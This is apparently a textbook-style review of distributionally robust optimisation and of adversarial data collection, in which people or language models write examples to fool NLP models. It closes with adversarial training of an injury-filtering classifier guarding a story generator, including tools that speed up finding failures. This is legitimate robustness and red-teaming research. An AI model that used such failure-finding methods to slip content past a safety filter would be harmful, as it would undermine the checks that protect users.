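One can also let the adversary pick any slice that makes up at least a share α of the data. The loss on the worst such slice is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which investors use to measure a portfolio's average loss in its worst outcomes. With n training examples, CVaR is the mean of the αn highest losses. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) defines U as the set of every Q for which the training distribution P is a mixture βQ + (1 − β)R, where β is at least α and R is any other distribution.

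Suppose ten examples have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 1.0 and 2.0. The average is 0.5. With α = 20%, the worst slice contains the last two examples, and CVaR is 1.5. Raising α to 100% gives the average, and lowering it towards zero gives the single highest loss.

Training programs usually calculate CVaR in another form, which *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) gives as

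CVaR = min over t of { t + (1/α) · E[max(ℓ − t, 0)] }.

In the example, t = 0.6 is one of the best values. The last two losses exceed it by 0.4 and 1.4, so the average excess over all ten examples is 0.18, and the formula gives 0.6 + 0.18/0.2 = 1.5. This form replaces a search over slices with a search for one number. Only the examples with losses above t affect the next model update.

Minimising CVaR can change a model a great deal. Duchi and Namkoong analyse predicting values from several groups with a single number, using squared error as the loss. If 90% of the values are centred on 0 and 10% on 10, ordinary training predicts 1. The squared distance from this prediction to the group's centre is 1 for the common group and 81 for the rare one. As α shrinks towards zero, the CVaR solution approaches 5, where both squared distances are 25. This prediction is much better for the rare group,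 but the average squared distance rises from 9 to 25.

### What the guarantee covers

A model's CVaR at level α is its average loss on the share α of the data where its loss is highest. Its average loss on any subpopulation at least that large therefore cannot exceed its CVaR, even if nobody has identified that subpopulation. Developers only need to choose a minimum size for the groups they want to protect.

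Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, wanted such a guarantee for services like speech recognition, where error rates can be high for a minority accent but the data don't record speakers' accents. They proved a similar bound for a ball around the training distribution. It is tightest when losses vary much more between groups than within them. Otherwise, both this bound and the CVaR bound can be very loose. If a classifier misclassifies 10% of every group, the worst 10% slice consists entirely of errors. The CVaR bound for a group that makes up 10% of the data is then 100%, although the group's actual error is 10%.

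Lowering an upper bound on a group's loss doesn't necessarily lower the loss itself. Duchi and Namkoong acknowledge that DRO has no guaranteed advantage over ordinary training under shifts other than the worst one. They also show that protection against large shifts can require more data. For one of the sets of shifts they study, halving the distance to the best achievable worst-case loss takes about eight times as many examples, compared with about four times at the usual statistical rate.

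The more recent *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, 2026) derives bounds on the loss in the actual target environment for a finite number of training examples. It also proposes ways to set the strength of DRO when developers know the shift's approximate size or its direction.

### Data outside the training distribution

The adversary in CVaR can only reweight the training distribution, so the guarantee doesn't cover night photographs if the training data contain none. Duchi and Namkoong mention sets of distributions based on the Wasserstein distance, which do include new inputs, but these are much harder to compute with. Hu and colleagues associate them with robustness to adversarial perturbations.

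No other training method can remove this limit without further assumptions. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) studies a learner that has labelled training examples and unlabelled examples from the target distribution. It proves that learning can fail when the training and target inputs are not similar, even if the relation between input and label is the same in both. Learning can also fail when the inputs are similar but no available classifier does well on both distributions.

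A hypothetical example illustrates the need for similar inputs. Two worlds have the same daytime photographs of birds, with the same labels. They also have the same night photographs, but with the waterbird and landbird labels swapped. Within each world, a given photograph always has the same correct label, so the relation between input and label doesn't change between day and night. A learner that trains on daytime labels gets the same data in both worlds and produces the same classifier. If that classifier is right on 90% of the night photographs in one world, it is right on 10% of them in the other.

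Real birds don't change in this way, and a network that has learned to recognise their shape by day may well recognise it at night. But this is an assumption about birds and photographs that doesn't follow from the mathematics of DRO. Ben David and colleagues also found pairs of tasks with indistinguishable input data where reweighting the training examples to resemble the target greatly helped on one task and seriously hurt on the other.

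### Why a free choice of slice can change nothing

Even within the training distribution, CVaR has a serious limitation for classification. Accuracy corresponds to the 0–1 loss, which is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. Let e be a classifier's average error, and let the adversary choose any slice containing a share α of the data.

If e is smaller than α, the adversary puts every error into the slice and fills the rest of it with correct predictions. The error on the slice is then e/α. If e is at least α, there are enough errors to fill the whole slice, and its error is 100%. Therefore

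worst-slice error = min(1, e/α),

a formula that Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, state and prove.

Since α is fixed, the worst-slice error depends only on the classifier's average error e. With α = 20%, a classifier with an average error of 6% has a worst-slice error of 30%, and one with an average error of 4% has a worst-slice error of 20%. The classifier with the lowest average error therefore always has the lowest worst-slice error, though others may tie with it. For example, average errors of 25% and 40% both give a worst-slice error of 100%.

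Hu and colleagues proved the same equivalence for balls based on f-divergences, a broad family of measures of how much two distributions differ. So choosing between trained classifiers by each one's error on its own worst slice gives the same result as choosing by average accuracy, except when there are ties.

The result depends on the adversary choosing a new slice for each classifier, so it doesn't apply to a fixed set of hard examples such as ImageNet-A. Two classifiers with the same average error can have very different errors on a fixed set. But a classifier that improves on that set may make new errors elsewhere, and its average error falls only if the improvement outweighs them.

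Classifiers are trained on a smooth substitute for the 0–1 loss, because the 0–1 loss stays constant under most small changes to the parameters and so doesn't show which way to adjust them. One such substitute is the logistic loss, which grows with the model's confidence in a wrong answer. DRO with a smooth loss can produce a different classifier, but Hu and colleagues give two reasons not to expect much from it. With unlimited data and a model that can represent any function, DRO has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution. And for binary classifiers in practice, ordinary training with a steeper loss, one that penalises bad errors more heavily, could settle on any solution that DRO training settles on. A steeper loss makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers without preparing it for any particular shift.

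The equivalence doesn't apply to the example with the values 0 and 10 because squared errors differ in size. One prediction can produce many small errors where another produces a few large ones, which is impossible when every error counts as 1.

Randomised classifiers also avoid it. Zhai and colleagues give an example with five classifiers, each 90% accurate, where at least four of the five are right on every example. Each classifier is wrong on every example in its worst 10% slice. Picking one of the five at random for each prediction keeps the average error at 10%, but no example has more than a 20% chance of an error, so CVaR falls from 100% to 20%. The example is a little too convenient, since a majority vote of the five would be right every time. But Zhai and colleagues prove that a randomised classifier never has a higher CVaR than a deterministic one with the same average error.

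### How named groups change the answer

In group DRO, the developers divide the training data into named groups, and the adversary can change only the proportions of those groups. It must give every example in a group the same weight, including those the model gets right.

U then contains every mixture of the groups. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the highest of them. As *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) explains, the worst mixture is therefore the worst group on its own, and group DRO solves

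min over θ of max over g of E_g[ℓ(θ; x, y)],

where E_g is the average over group g.

In a dataset where 95% of the examples belong to a common group and 5% to a rare one, one model might rely more than another on a shortcut that works for the common group.

| | Shortcut model | Other model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the common group | 98% | 92% |
| Accuracy on the rare group | 40% | 85% |
| Average accuracy, 95/5 mix | 95.1% | 91.65% |
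| Worst-group accuracy | 40% | 85% |
| Error on the worst 5% slice, chosen freely | 98% | 100% |
| Average accuracy, 50/50 mix | 69% | 88.5% |

Ordinary training selects the shortcut model because of its higher average accuracy, and so does the free choice of slice. Group DRO selects the other model, which is 19.5 points more accurate on a test with equal groups but 3.45 points less accurate if the groups keep their original proportions. The two models are equally accurate when the rare group makes up about 12% of the data, so group DRO is worthwhile here only if the developers expect that group's share to more than double.

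A group DRO program usually shifts weight toward the worst group gradually. After each step, it multiplies the weight of group g by exp(ν · loss of g) and rescales the weights to add up to 1, where ν controls how fast they change. Suppose both groups start with a weight of 0.5 and ν is 1. If we use the shortcut model's errors of 0.02 and 0.60 as the losses, the rare group's weight rises to 0.64 after one step.

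Preparing for a world that contains only the rare group may be too cautious. Hu and colleagues therefore propose limiting how far the proportions can move. With one measure of distance, and for shifts that are not too large, the objective becomes

average error + √δ · (standard deviation of the group errors),

where δ is the limit on the shift. With δ = 0.5, the rare group's share can rise from 5% to about 20%. The worst-case error is then 13.8% for the shortcut model and 9.4% for the other one, so this milder objective also favours the second model. In a test on letter recognition with a similar limit, the method lowered the error under the worst mix of classes from 36.6% to 22.5%, though the ordinary error rose from 14.3% to 19.3%.

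Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, and the groups have to match the shift. Dividing bird photographs by background won't help if the model's weakness is small birds. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) tries to do without group labels by protecting performance on every sufficiently large subpopulation that differs in its mix of inputs.

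For language models, *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups problems by how often the model currently solves them and updates the groups during training. These groups need no labels, but they depend on the model's own errors, so the adversary regains some of its freedom. The equivalence still doesn't carry over directly, because a language model that samples its answers is a randomised classifier whose success rate on each problem can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

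### When the groups are the labels

If only the label frequencies change, the natural groups are the labels. Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2020) studied this case on ImageNet in *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation*. A ResNet-50 had an average error of about 24%, but its error on some classes was as high as 80%. An adversary could raise the average error a lot by making those classes more common, without changing any images.

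With a thousand classes, preparing for the single worst one would be extreme. One alternative is to minimise the average loss over the k worst classes. Zhang and colleagues instead allow any label distribution within a distance r of the real one, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Their algorithm starts with equal weights on all classes and raises the weights of those with high losses. If the weights move further than r from the real label frequencies, it pulls them back. It also caps the losses used to set the weights, because a few noisy losses could otherwise make training unstable.

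Under the most damaging label distributions, this lowered the error by about 8 points on the training data but only about 2.5 points on the validation data. The gap between training and validation performance grew as r increased. The method had partly learned the hard classes and partly memorised their training examples.

Weights fixed in advance worked worse. Zhang and colleagues calculated the most damaging label distributions for an ordinary model and used them as constant weights to train a new one. The new model did not improve on the hard classes in the same way, and it did much worse on the easy ones. They attribute this to the new model having to fit difficult patterns from the start. This is a reason to be cautious about selecting hard examples once with a filter model and giving them extra weight throughout training.

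### Models that fit every training example

When a large network fits its training data almost perfectly, every weighted average of the losses is close to zero, so the same solutions nearly minimize both the ordinary training objective and the DRO objective. Any difference between the two methods then depends on which of these solutions each one reaches. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that in some models the weights do not affect which solution training reaches.

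The argument is easiest to follow for a linear model with more parameters than training examples. Take three parameters that start at zero, and two examples with inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1), both with the correct output 1. Under the squared loss, each update adds a multiple of the first input and a multiple of the second, so the parameters always have the form (a, b, b). The only solution of this form that fits both examples is (1, 0.5, 0.5). Training from zero can't reach other perfect solutions, such as (1, 1, 0), however the examples are weighted.

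The weights do affect how fast the model gets there. Suppose each step removes 10% of the remaining error on the second example. After ten steps, 35% of the error is left. With four times the weight, each step removes 40%, and less than 1% is left after ten steps. After a hundred steps, almost no error is left in either case. This is why reweighting can help when training stops early, which *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) studies in more detail.

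Zhai and colleagues extended the result to very wide neural networks. As the width grows, the difference between a reweighted network's predictions and an ordinary network's shrinks to zero. For linear classifiers with the logistic loss, the parameters grow without limit, but their direction approaches that of the classifier with the largest margin between the two classes. That direction depends on the positions of the training examples, not their weights.

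Regularisation that penalises large changes to the parameters can restore the influence of the example weights, but only if the penalty is strong enough to prevent a near-perfect fit. If the training loss still falls below a small number ε, the reweighted network's predictions differ from those of one trained without reweighting by at most about √ε. Under a strong penalty, the model can't fit every example, and the weights affect which ones it fits badly.

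Sagawa and colleagues saw this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which blond men are rare. With the usual weak penalty, ordinary training and group DRO both fitted every training group almost perfectly but classified only 41.1% of the worst test group correctly. With a much stronger penalty, ordinary training fitted only 40.4% of the training examples in its worst group, while group DRO fitted 93.4% in its worst group and raised worst-group test accuracy to 86.7%. According to *STaR-DRO* (2026), a group-reweighting method for a language model with three billion parameters also works best with strong regularisation, because the model may otherwise memorise the hard groups.

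The theorems assume linear or extremely wide models, long training, and example weights that don't shrink to zero, so they don't describe every network. On Waterbirds, group DRO raised worst-group test accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9% even though the network fitted all its training data, which the theory would not predict.

These results also don't apply to methods that remove examples or add new ones. If we drop the first example from the linear model above, training ends at (0, 0.5, 0.5) instead of (1, 0.5, 0.5). Adversarial filtering and adversarial data collection can therefore change the final model where reweighting can't. Zhai and colleagues recommend more training data or a better starting point, such as a model already trained on a large dataset. They also suggest loss functions that leave wider margins around small groups.

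### Why the worst slice attracts mislabelled examples

If the slice can be any set of examples, the worst slice collects those with the highest loss, including mislabelled ones. If 50 of 1,000 training examples are mislabelled, and a model predicts the true answer for all 50 and for all but 30 of the rest, it appears to make 80 errors. With α = 10%, the worst slice holds 100 examples, including all 50 mislabelled ones, so they make up half of the slice but only 5% of the data. As the model improves, its real errors drop out of the slice, but the mislabelled examples stay until the model memorises them.

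*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) tested DRO on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. On the original 5,049 training records, two forms of DRO were less accurate than ordinary training, both on average and on the worst demographic group, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. Zhai and colleagues then removed the 200 records with the highest loss under an ordinary model, retrained the model, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 records. On the remaining data, DRO was stable and performed well. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ordinary training lost little accuracy, but DRO became unstable again and much less accurate.

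The flipped labels are the clearer evidence, because the records with the highest loss need not be mistakes. Some people reoffend unexpectedly, and a correct record of this looks like an error. *Contextures* (2025), which describes the same experiment, acknowledges that not all the removed records were true outliers.

Named groups reduce the problem, since a mislabelled example gets no more weight than the rest of its group. But if the groups are defined partly by label, a wrong label also puts an example in the wrong group. In Waterbirds, roughly 3,500 training images show landbirds on land. If 1% of them had the wrong label, about 35 landbirds would be grouped with the 56 real waterbirds on land, and group DRO would give both the same high weight.

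To reduce the influence of outliers, *DORO* excludes the fraction ε of examples with the highest losses in each training batch, then minimises CVaR or a similar objective on the rest. This made DRO more accurate and more stable on the original COMPAS data. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) combines robustness to shift and to outliers in another way. Its method reduces to ordinary DRO when the data contain no outliers, and to ordinary outlier-resistant learning when there is no shift.

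Someone still has to choose ε, and a high loss doesn't show whether an example is mislabelled or merely rare. Ignoring the 2% of Waterbirds images with the highest loss would drop about 96 images at a time, which could include all 56 waterbirds on land.

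## Experiments in which people write examples to fool a model

Adding new examples can change a large network, while giving more weight to existing hard examples may not change it. In adversarial data collection, people write new examples that a given model gets wrong. Experiments from 2019 to 2022 tested whether training on these examples also helps on other data, with conflicting results. The experiments used models with a few hundred million parameters, trained on one task at a time, so the results may not hold for today's much larger general-purpose models.

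### How the collection works

Most of the experiments follow roughly the same steps.

1. A worker reads a passage, writes an example about it and gives the correct answer.
2. The model answers at once, and the worker sees the result. If the model is right, the worker can usually try again.
3. If the model is wrong, other people check the example, because the writer may be the one who made the mistake.
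4. The writer earns a bonus for each confirmed error.
5. In some experiments, the researchers then retrain the model on the new examples and start another round against the improved version.

Adversarial filtering can only select examples already in a dataset. A writer who sees the model's answers can work out what it does badly and write more examples of that kind. This can expose weaknesses that no existing dataset covers, but it can also produce a lopsided dataset.

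### ANLI and AdversarialQA

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) collected a dataset called ANLI in three rounds, for the same task as SNLI and MultiNLI. Workers received a passage and a label, and wrote a sentence that followed from the passage, contradicted it or did neither, depending on the label. One passage describes a crowd chanting the name of a goose that has run onto a rugby pitch. The worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, but the model labeled it "neither".

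The workers wrote examples to fool BERT in round 1 and groups of RoBERTa models in rounds 2 and 3. Before each new round, Nie and colleagues added the earlier examples to the models' training data. Confirmed errors made up 18% of the examples in round 1, 8% in round 2 and 9% in round 3. Round 3 also introduced new kinds of text, such as news and fiction. The test data contain only confirmed errors, while the training data also include examples that the models got right.

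Nie and colleagues compared two training sets of the same size to separate the effect of ANLI from that of extra data. One contained only SNLI and MultiNLI, and the other replaced part of that data with ANLI examples. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy on validation data.

| Training data | ANLI round 1 | ANLI round 2 | ANLI round 3 | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MultiNLI | 48.0% | 24.8% | 31.1% | 93.2% | 90.8% |
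| Same size, partly ANLI | 73.3% | 42.4% | 40.5% | 93.3% | 90.8% |

Training on ANLI greatly improved accuracy on ANLI without reducing it on the ordinary datasets. But some of the improvement may come from a new shortcut, predicting labels from the workers' wording alone. RoBERTa trained on all the data scored 48.9% on the round 2 test and 44.4% on the round 3 test. A version given only the workers' sentences, without the passages, scored 46.3% and 42.8%. When trained without ANLI, this version had scored about 30%, slightly below chance. The wording therefore predicts some of the labels, and RoBERTa may have learned little more than this shortcut for these two rounds. In round 1, it scored 73.8% with the passages and 49.7% without them, so it clearly learned to use the passages too.

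Training on ANLI also improved RoBERTa's accuracy on some tests that other researchers had built. Accuracy rose from 62.1% to 80.6% on sentences that require numerical reasoning, and by about 4 points on antonyms. It changed by less than a point on tests of negation, word overlap, sentence length and spelling errors. Numbers and quantities play a role in 38% of the round 1 examples that Nie and colleagues analysed and 32% of those from round 2, so the largest gain was on a type of difficulty that the workers had often used.

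In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) collected AdversarialQA, a dataset of questions that workers wrote to fool a model. Each answer is a short stretch of a given passage, taken from SQuAD, a widely used set of questions about Wikipedia articles. They scored the model's answer against the worker's by F1, which combines the share of the model's words that are in the worker's answer with the share of the worker's words that are in the model's. If the worker's answer is "New York" and the model's is "New York City", these shares are 2/3 and 1, and F1 is 80%. The model's answer counted as correct if F1 was above 40%, and the worker had to keep trying until the model answered incorrectly.

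Bartolo and colleagues had workers write questions to fool each of three models, BiDAF (an older network), BERT and RoBERTa, and collected 10,000 training questions against each. The workers fooled BiDAF in 59% of their attempts, BERT in 47% and RoBERTa in 44%.

Much of the benefit of training on these questions carried over from one model to another. On questions that RoBERTa could not answer after training on SQuAD, it reached an F1 of 39.9% after training on questions written to fool BiDAF, and 41.0% after training on questions written to fool RoBERTa itself. But models trained on questions written to fool stronger models did worse on ordinary questions. People also found the questions written to fool stronger models harder, with an F1 of 78.5% on the BiDAF questions and 73.7% on the RoBERTa questions, so some of the difficulty may be ambiguity that no model could learn to resolve.

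### A randomised comparison

AdversarialQA and SQuAD differ in their writers, instructions and pay, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of trying to fool a model. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned workers to three groups. One tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without a model.

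Workers read passages made up of the first 100 words of Wikipedia articles and wrote five questions about each. All three groups used the same 10,000 passages and earned $0.75 per passage. Workers in the two adversarial groups earned another $0.15 for each question that fooled the model, so they could double their pay. The study took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced about 50,000 questions per group.

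Kaushik and colleagues then built three training sets from the passages on which at least one question had fooled BERT. If k of the five questions about a passage had fooled it, they took k questions for each set:

- the fooled set contains the k questions that fooled BERT,
- the random set contains k questions drawn at random from the five that the BERT group wrote, whether or not they fooled it, and
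- the standard set contains k questions from the group that wrote without a model.

Each set has 11,330 training questions. They built three more sets in the same way for ELECTRA, with 14,556 questions each.

The difference between the random and standard sets shows the effect of asking people to fool a model. The difference between the fooled and random sets shows the effect of keeping only the successful attempts, since the workers, passages, instructions and pay are the same. This second difference understates the effect, because about half or more of the questions in the random set also fooled the model, judging by the number of questions per passage.

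Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on each set, ten times each. They tested the models on AdversarialQA and on the 12 MRQA datasets, whose questions cover biomedical articles, textbooks, film plots, news and other material. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers, averaged over the three parts of AdversarialQA and over the 12 MRQA datasets.

| Model the workers tried to fool | Trained model | AdversarialQA: standard / random / fooled | 12 other datasets: standard / random / fooled |
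|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | BERT | 17.7 / 19.5 / 16.9 | 33.2 / 30.2 / 23.4 |
| BERT | RoBERTa | 24.3 / 33.5 / 32.8 | 43.9 / 42.6 / 38.0 |
| BERT | ELECTRA | 20.6 / 24.0 / 20.6 | 35.9 / 34.5 / 29.5 |
| ELECTRA | BERT | 6.7 / 8.1 / 7.5 | 17.2 / 16.5 / 15.1 |
| ELECTRA | RoBERTa | 25.1 / 30.6 / 30.2 | 45.6 / 45.0 / 43.4 |
| ELECTRA | ELECTRA | 15.1 / 15.6 / 16.3 | 20.8 / 20.1 / 21.0 |

Training on adversarial questions raised RoBERTa's scores on AdversarialQA by 5 to 9 points and helped the other models much less. On the 12 other datasets, training on standard questions gave better results in every row of the table except the last. For questions written against BERT, training only on those that fooled the model lowered scores by 6 to 10 points compared with training on standard questions. Training on random sets of the questions written against BERT lowered scores by 0.6 to 3 points. Most of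 the loss therefore came from keeping only the questions that fooled the model.

BERT and ELECTRA did far worse with the questions from the ELECTRA half of the study, even after training on that half's standard set, which is larger than the BERT half's. Training may have been unstable for these two models, so RoBERTa's results are probably more reliable.

Training on adversarial questions did help on one of the 12 datasets, DROP. RoBERTa answered 38.1% of DROP's questions correctly after training on the random set written against BERT, and 24.4% after training on the standard set. DROP's questions were also collected adversarially, and many require arithmetic. Averaged over all 12 datasets, RoBERTa scored 1.3 points lower after training on the random set than after training on the standard set. Without DROP, the gap is 2.6 points.

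Developers would normally add adversarial questions to the data they already have. After training on 23,100 existing questions, RoBERTa averaged 46.6% on the 12 datasets. Adding the standard set raised this to 47.7% and adding the random set raised it to 47.0%, but adding the fooled set lowered it to 42.2%. On AdversarialQA, the average rose from 26.7% to 28.7% with the standard set, 37.0% with the random set and 36.9% with the fooled set.

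The kinds of questions people wrote may explain the losses. Each validation set had 1,130 questions. In the standard set, 148 began with "when" and 220 with "who", compared with 50 and 159 in the set that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at finding dates and names, so workers who wanted the bonus asked about other things. A model trained on their questions therefore has fewer examples of these common types to learn from. A few workers instead wrote puzzles about the passage, such as asking for the number one less than the largest in the text. Kaushik and colleagues suggest having workers edit existing questions rather than write new ones.

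### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Kaushik and colleagues never retrained the models that the workers wrote against. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) suspected that one round was not enough to show the benefit, so they ran 20 in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. To make this affordable, they used only ten passages from old books on subjects such as sound, yellow fever and the life of Michael Faraday. Workers wrote sentences that did or did not follow from a passage.

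The experiment had three arms. Workers in the first wrote sentences without a model, those in the second tried to fool a fixed RoBERTa model, and those in the third tried to fool one that Wallace and colleagues retrained after every round. Nobody could work in more than one arm. Workers wrote 550 sentences per round in each arm, and other workers checked the labels. After 20 rounds, 7,684 sentences remained in the no-model arm, 7,102 in the fixed-model arm and 6,911 in the updated-model arm.

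For the test, three of the researchers and five other specialists wrote 1,000 sentences about the same ten passages. They aimed to cover a wide range of difficulties and did not try to fool a model. Workers were 93.2% accurate on these sentences.

Over the first four rounds, the model trained on ordinary sentences was the most accurate. Its accuracy then levelled off, while the other two models kept improving. After 20 rounds, the model trained on the updated-model sentences reached 84.4% accuracy and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary sentences, which implies that the latter was about 79% accurate. The result was similar but weaker for ALBERT, a newer model that was not used to collect the sentences. It reached 83.1% with the ordinary sentences, 84.6% with the fixed-model ones and 85.8% with the updated-model ones.

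The updated-model sentences were longer (12.1 words on average, compared with 10.1), more complex and more varied than the ordinary ones. Their labels were also harder to guess from the sentences alone. A model that didn't see the passages guessed 69.7% of them correctly, compared with 75.4% for the ordinary sentences. The updated-model sentences cost about twice as much per example, but Wallace and colleagues judge them the better value, because adding more ordinary sentences stopped helping.

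### Why the results disagree

The number of rounds is at best part of the explanation. Each round also added data, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of more rounds from the effect of more examples. Each arm had roughly 150 checked sentences per passage after four rounds and about 700 after 20. The fixed-model arm was in effect one long round, and it still beat ordinary collection by a statistically significant margin. Retraining the model helped further.

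A second randomised experiment found that adversarial questions helped with only one round of collection and very little data. Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021), in *Models in the Loop*, assigned workers at random to 20 ways of collecting questions and trained ELECTRA on 2,000 questions from each. Its average F1 on the 12 MRQA datasets was 52.0% with ordinary questions and 58.8% with adversarial ones, with gains on all 12. The gains were largest on SearchQA (20 points) and DROP (15 points), and averaged 4.7 points on the other ten. When they added 2,000 SQuAD questions to each training set, the advantage shrank from 6.8 points to 4.0.

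This contradicts Kaushik and colleagues' result on the same 12 datasets. One difference is how often the workers fooled the model. At least a quarter of the adversarial questions did so in Kaushik and colleagues' study, but only 1.9% were confirmed errors in *Models in the Loop*, where the workers faced a much stronger model that had already trained on AdversarialQA. Bartolo and colleagues also kept the unsuccessful questions, so nearly all their adversarial training data were questions the model had answered correctly. Among their 16 adversarial settings, the three with the lowest error rates also had the three highest averages on the 12 datasets.

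Both studies therefore suggest that questions written to fool a model make better training data when they aren't limited to those that succeed. But the random sets in Kaushik and colleagues' study also did slightly worse than the standard ones, so this can't fully explain why the two studies' results differ. The studies also used different passages and amounts of data. Chance may contribute too, since ELECTRA's scores varied by several points between training runs in Kaushik and colleagues' study. But chance is unlikely to explain the entire difference, because all 16 adversarial settings in *Models in the Loop* had a higher average than any of the four ordinary ones, though the closest two differed by only 0.2 points.

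The conflict between Wallace and colleagues and Kaushik and colleagues is easier to resolve, because Wallace and colleagues tested their models on new sentences about the training passages, while Kaushik and colleagues used passages from other sources. When Wallace and colleagues also tested on HANS and on a part of MultiNLI with unfamiliar kinds of text, all three arms did about equally well, and no better than the model they started from. Twenty rounds of adversarial writing improved the model a lot on the ten passages it trained on, but there is no sign that they helped elsewhere.

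It didn't hurt elsewhere either, perhaps because the starting model had already trained on more than 900,000 ordinary examples from SNLI and MultiNLI. In Kaushik and colleagues' study, existing data also offset some of the harm. For RoBERTa, the disadvantage of the random set written against BERT shrank from 1.3 points to 0.7 when the training data included the 23,100 existing questions.

The specialists' test may also have favoured the adversarial arms. The specialists wanted varied and challenging sentences, which is what people tend to write when they try to fool a model. Ordinary training data might have done better on ordinary sentences about the same passages. In Kaushik and colleagues' study, RoBERTa answered 74.4% of held-out standard questions correctly after training on the standard set from the BERT half, 72.5% after the random set and 67.9% after the fooled set. Wallace and colleagues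 found the same ranking on a validation set that combined sentences from all three arms, but two of those arms were adversarial.

### Questions written by language models

Writing questions that fool a strong model is slow. In the adversarial setting of *Models in the Loop* described above, each confirmed error took about 81 minutes (4,863 seconds). In most of the other settings, the language model BART suggested questions that workers could accept, edit or reject. In the fastest setting, workers also received suggested answers and saw the questions that the tested model did worst on. This cut the time per confirmed error to about 11 minutes (668 seconds) and raised the share of confirmed errors from 1.9% to 9.5%.

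Training on these questions, rather than on questions that people wrote adversarially without help, raised ELECTRA's F1 on the two hardest parts of AdversarialQA by 2 to 3 points but lowered its average on the 12 other datasets from 58.8% to 55.2%. A tool that finds errors faster can therefore produce training data that generalises less well.

*Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) used models instead of people to write questions. One model picked possible answers from SQuAD passages, and BART, trained on SQuAD and AdversarialQA, wrote a question for each. Six question-answering models then tried to answer each question. If at least five gave the intended answer, the researchers kept the question unchanged. If fewer did but at least two agreed on an answer, the researchers kept the question with that answer instead. They discarded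 the rest. This process imitates the style of adversarial questions but doesn't require them to fool a model, and it favours questions that several models answer in the same way.

The researchers trained RoBERTa on about 315,000 of these questions, then on SQuAD and AdversarialQA. They compared it with versions trained only on human-written questions, and randomly assigned workers to try to fool each version.

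| RoBERTa's training data | F1 on AdversarialQA (BiDAF / BERT / RoBERTa questions) | Share of new questions that fooled it |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 64.2 / 43.3 / 26.4 | 20.7% |
| SQuAD and AdversarialQA | 73.9 / 64.8 / 53.1 | 17.6% |
| The same, after the machine-written questions | 76.0 / 68.3 / 58.0 | 8.8% |

Adding AdversarialQA to the training data raised scores on the AdversarialQA test questions by 10 to 27 points but made the model only slightly harder to fool. Adding the machine-written questions raised those scores by only 2 to 5 points but halved the share of questions that fooled the model. A fixed adversarial test can therefore be a poor guide to how a model will do against people looking for new errors.

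The machine-written questions also improved performance on nine of the 12 MRQA datasets, by up to 8.8 points. But this comparison has no size-matched control, so some of the gains may come from the number of new questions. Training on more ordinary machine-written questions might also have helped.

An earlier step of the same study did control for size. BART wrote about 87,600 questions after training on SQuAD alone, and the same number after training on both SQuAD and AdversarialQA. The second set raised RoBERTa's F1 by 7 to 12 points on the three parts of AdversarialQA and by 2 points on SQuAD. The adversarial examples therefore made BART's questions more useful, at least for these tests, though BART also had more examples to learn from. Training on human-written questions still worked much better on the hard tests. A model trained only on machine-written questions scored about 21 points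 lower on the BERT questions than one trained on SQuAD and AdversarialQA.

BART is small by today's standards, and it often wrote questions that didn't match the intended answer. Current language models write much better questions, which could make filtering less important. But better questions alone would not prevent the problem Kaushik and colleagues found, where searching for a model's errors leaves out common kinds of question.

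### The effort needed to find a failure

Some models fail so rarely on ordinary data that a normal test can hardly measure an improvement. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) studied such a case in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. Their classifier was meant to filter the output of a story-writing language model. It read three sentences of a story and a proposed next sentence, and had to reject the new sentence if it described an injury to a character. They set the threshold so strictly that the classifier also rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences.

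Ziegler and colleagues collected adversarial examples in three stages. Contractors first wrote 1,492 examples by hand. The language model GPT-3 then paraphrased examples like these to produce 12,514 more. Finally, contractors wrote 4,904 examples with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's estimate of injury. After each stage, the researchers trained a new classifier. They removed one ordinary example for every adversarial one they added, so the training set stayed at 166,210 examples.

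| | Before adversarial training | After all three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in ordinary stories | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

Adversarial training doubled the effort needed to find a failure without visibly worsening performance on ordinary stories. However, the test on ordinary stories had little power to detect a change. Two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true miss rate from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so the rate could have risen or fallen severalfold without clearly changing the result.

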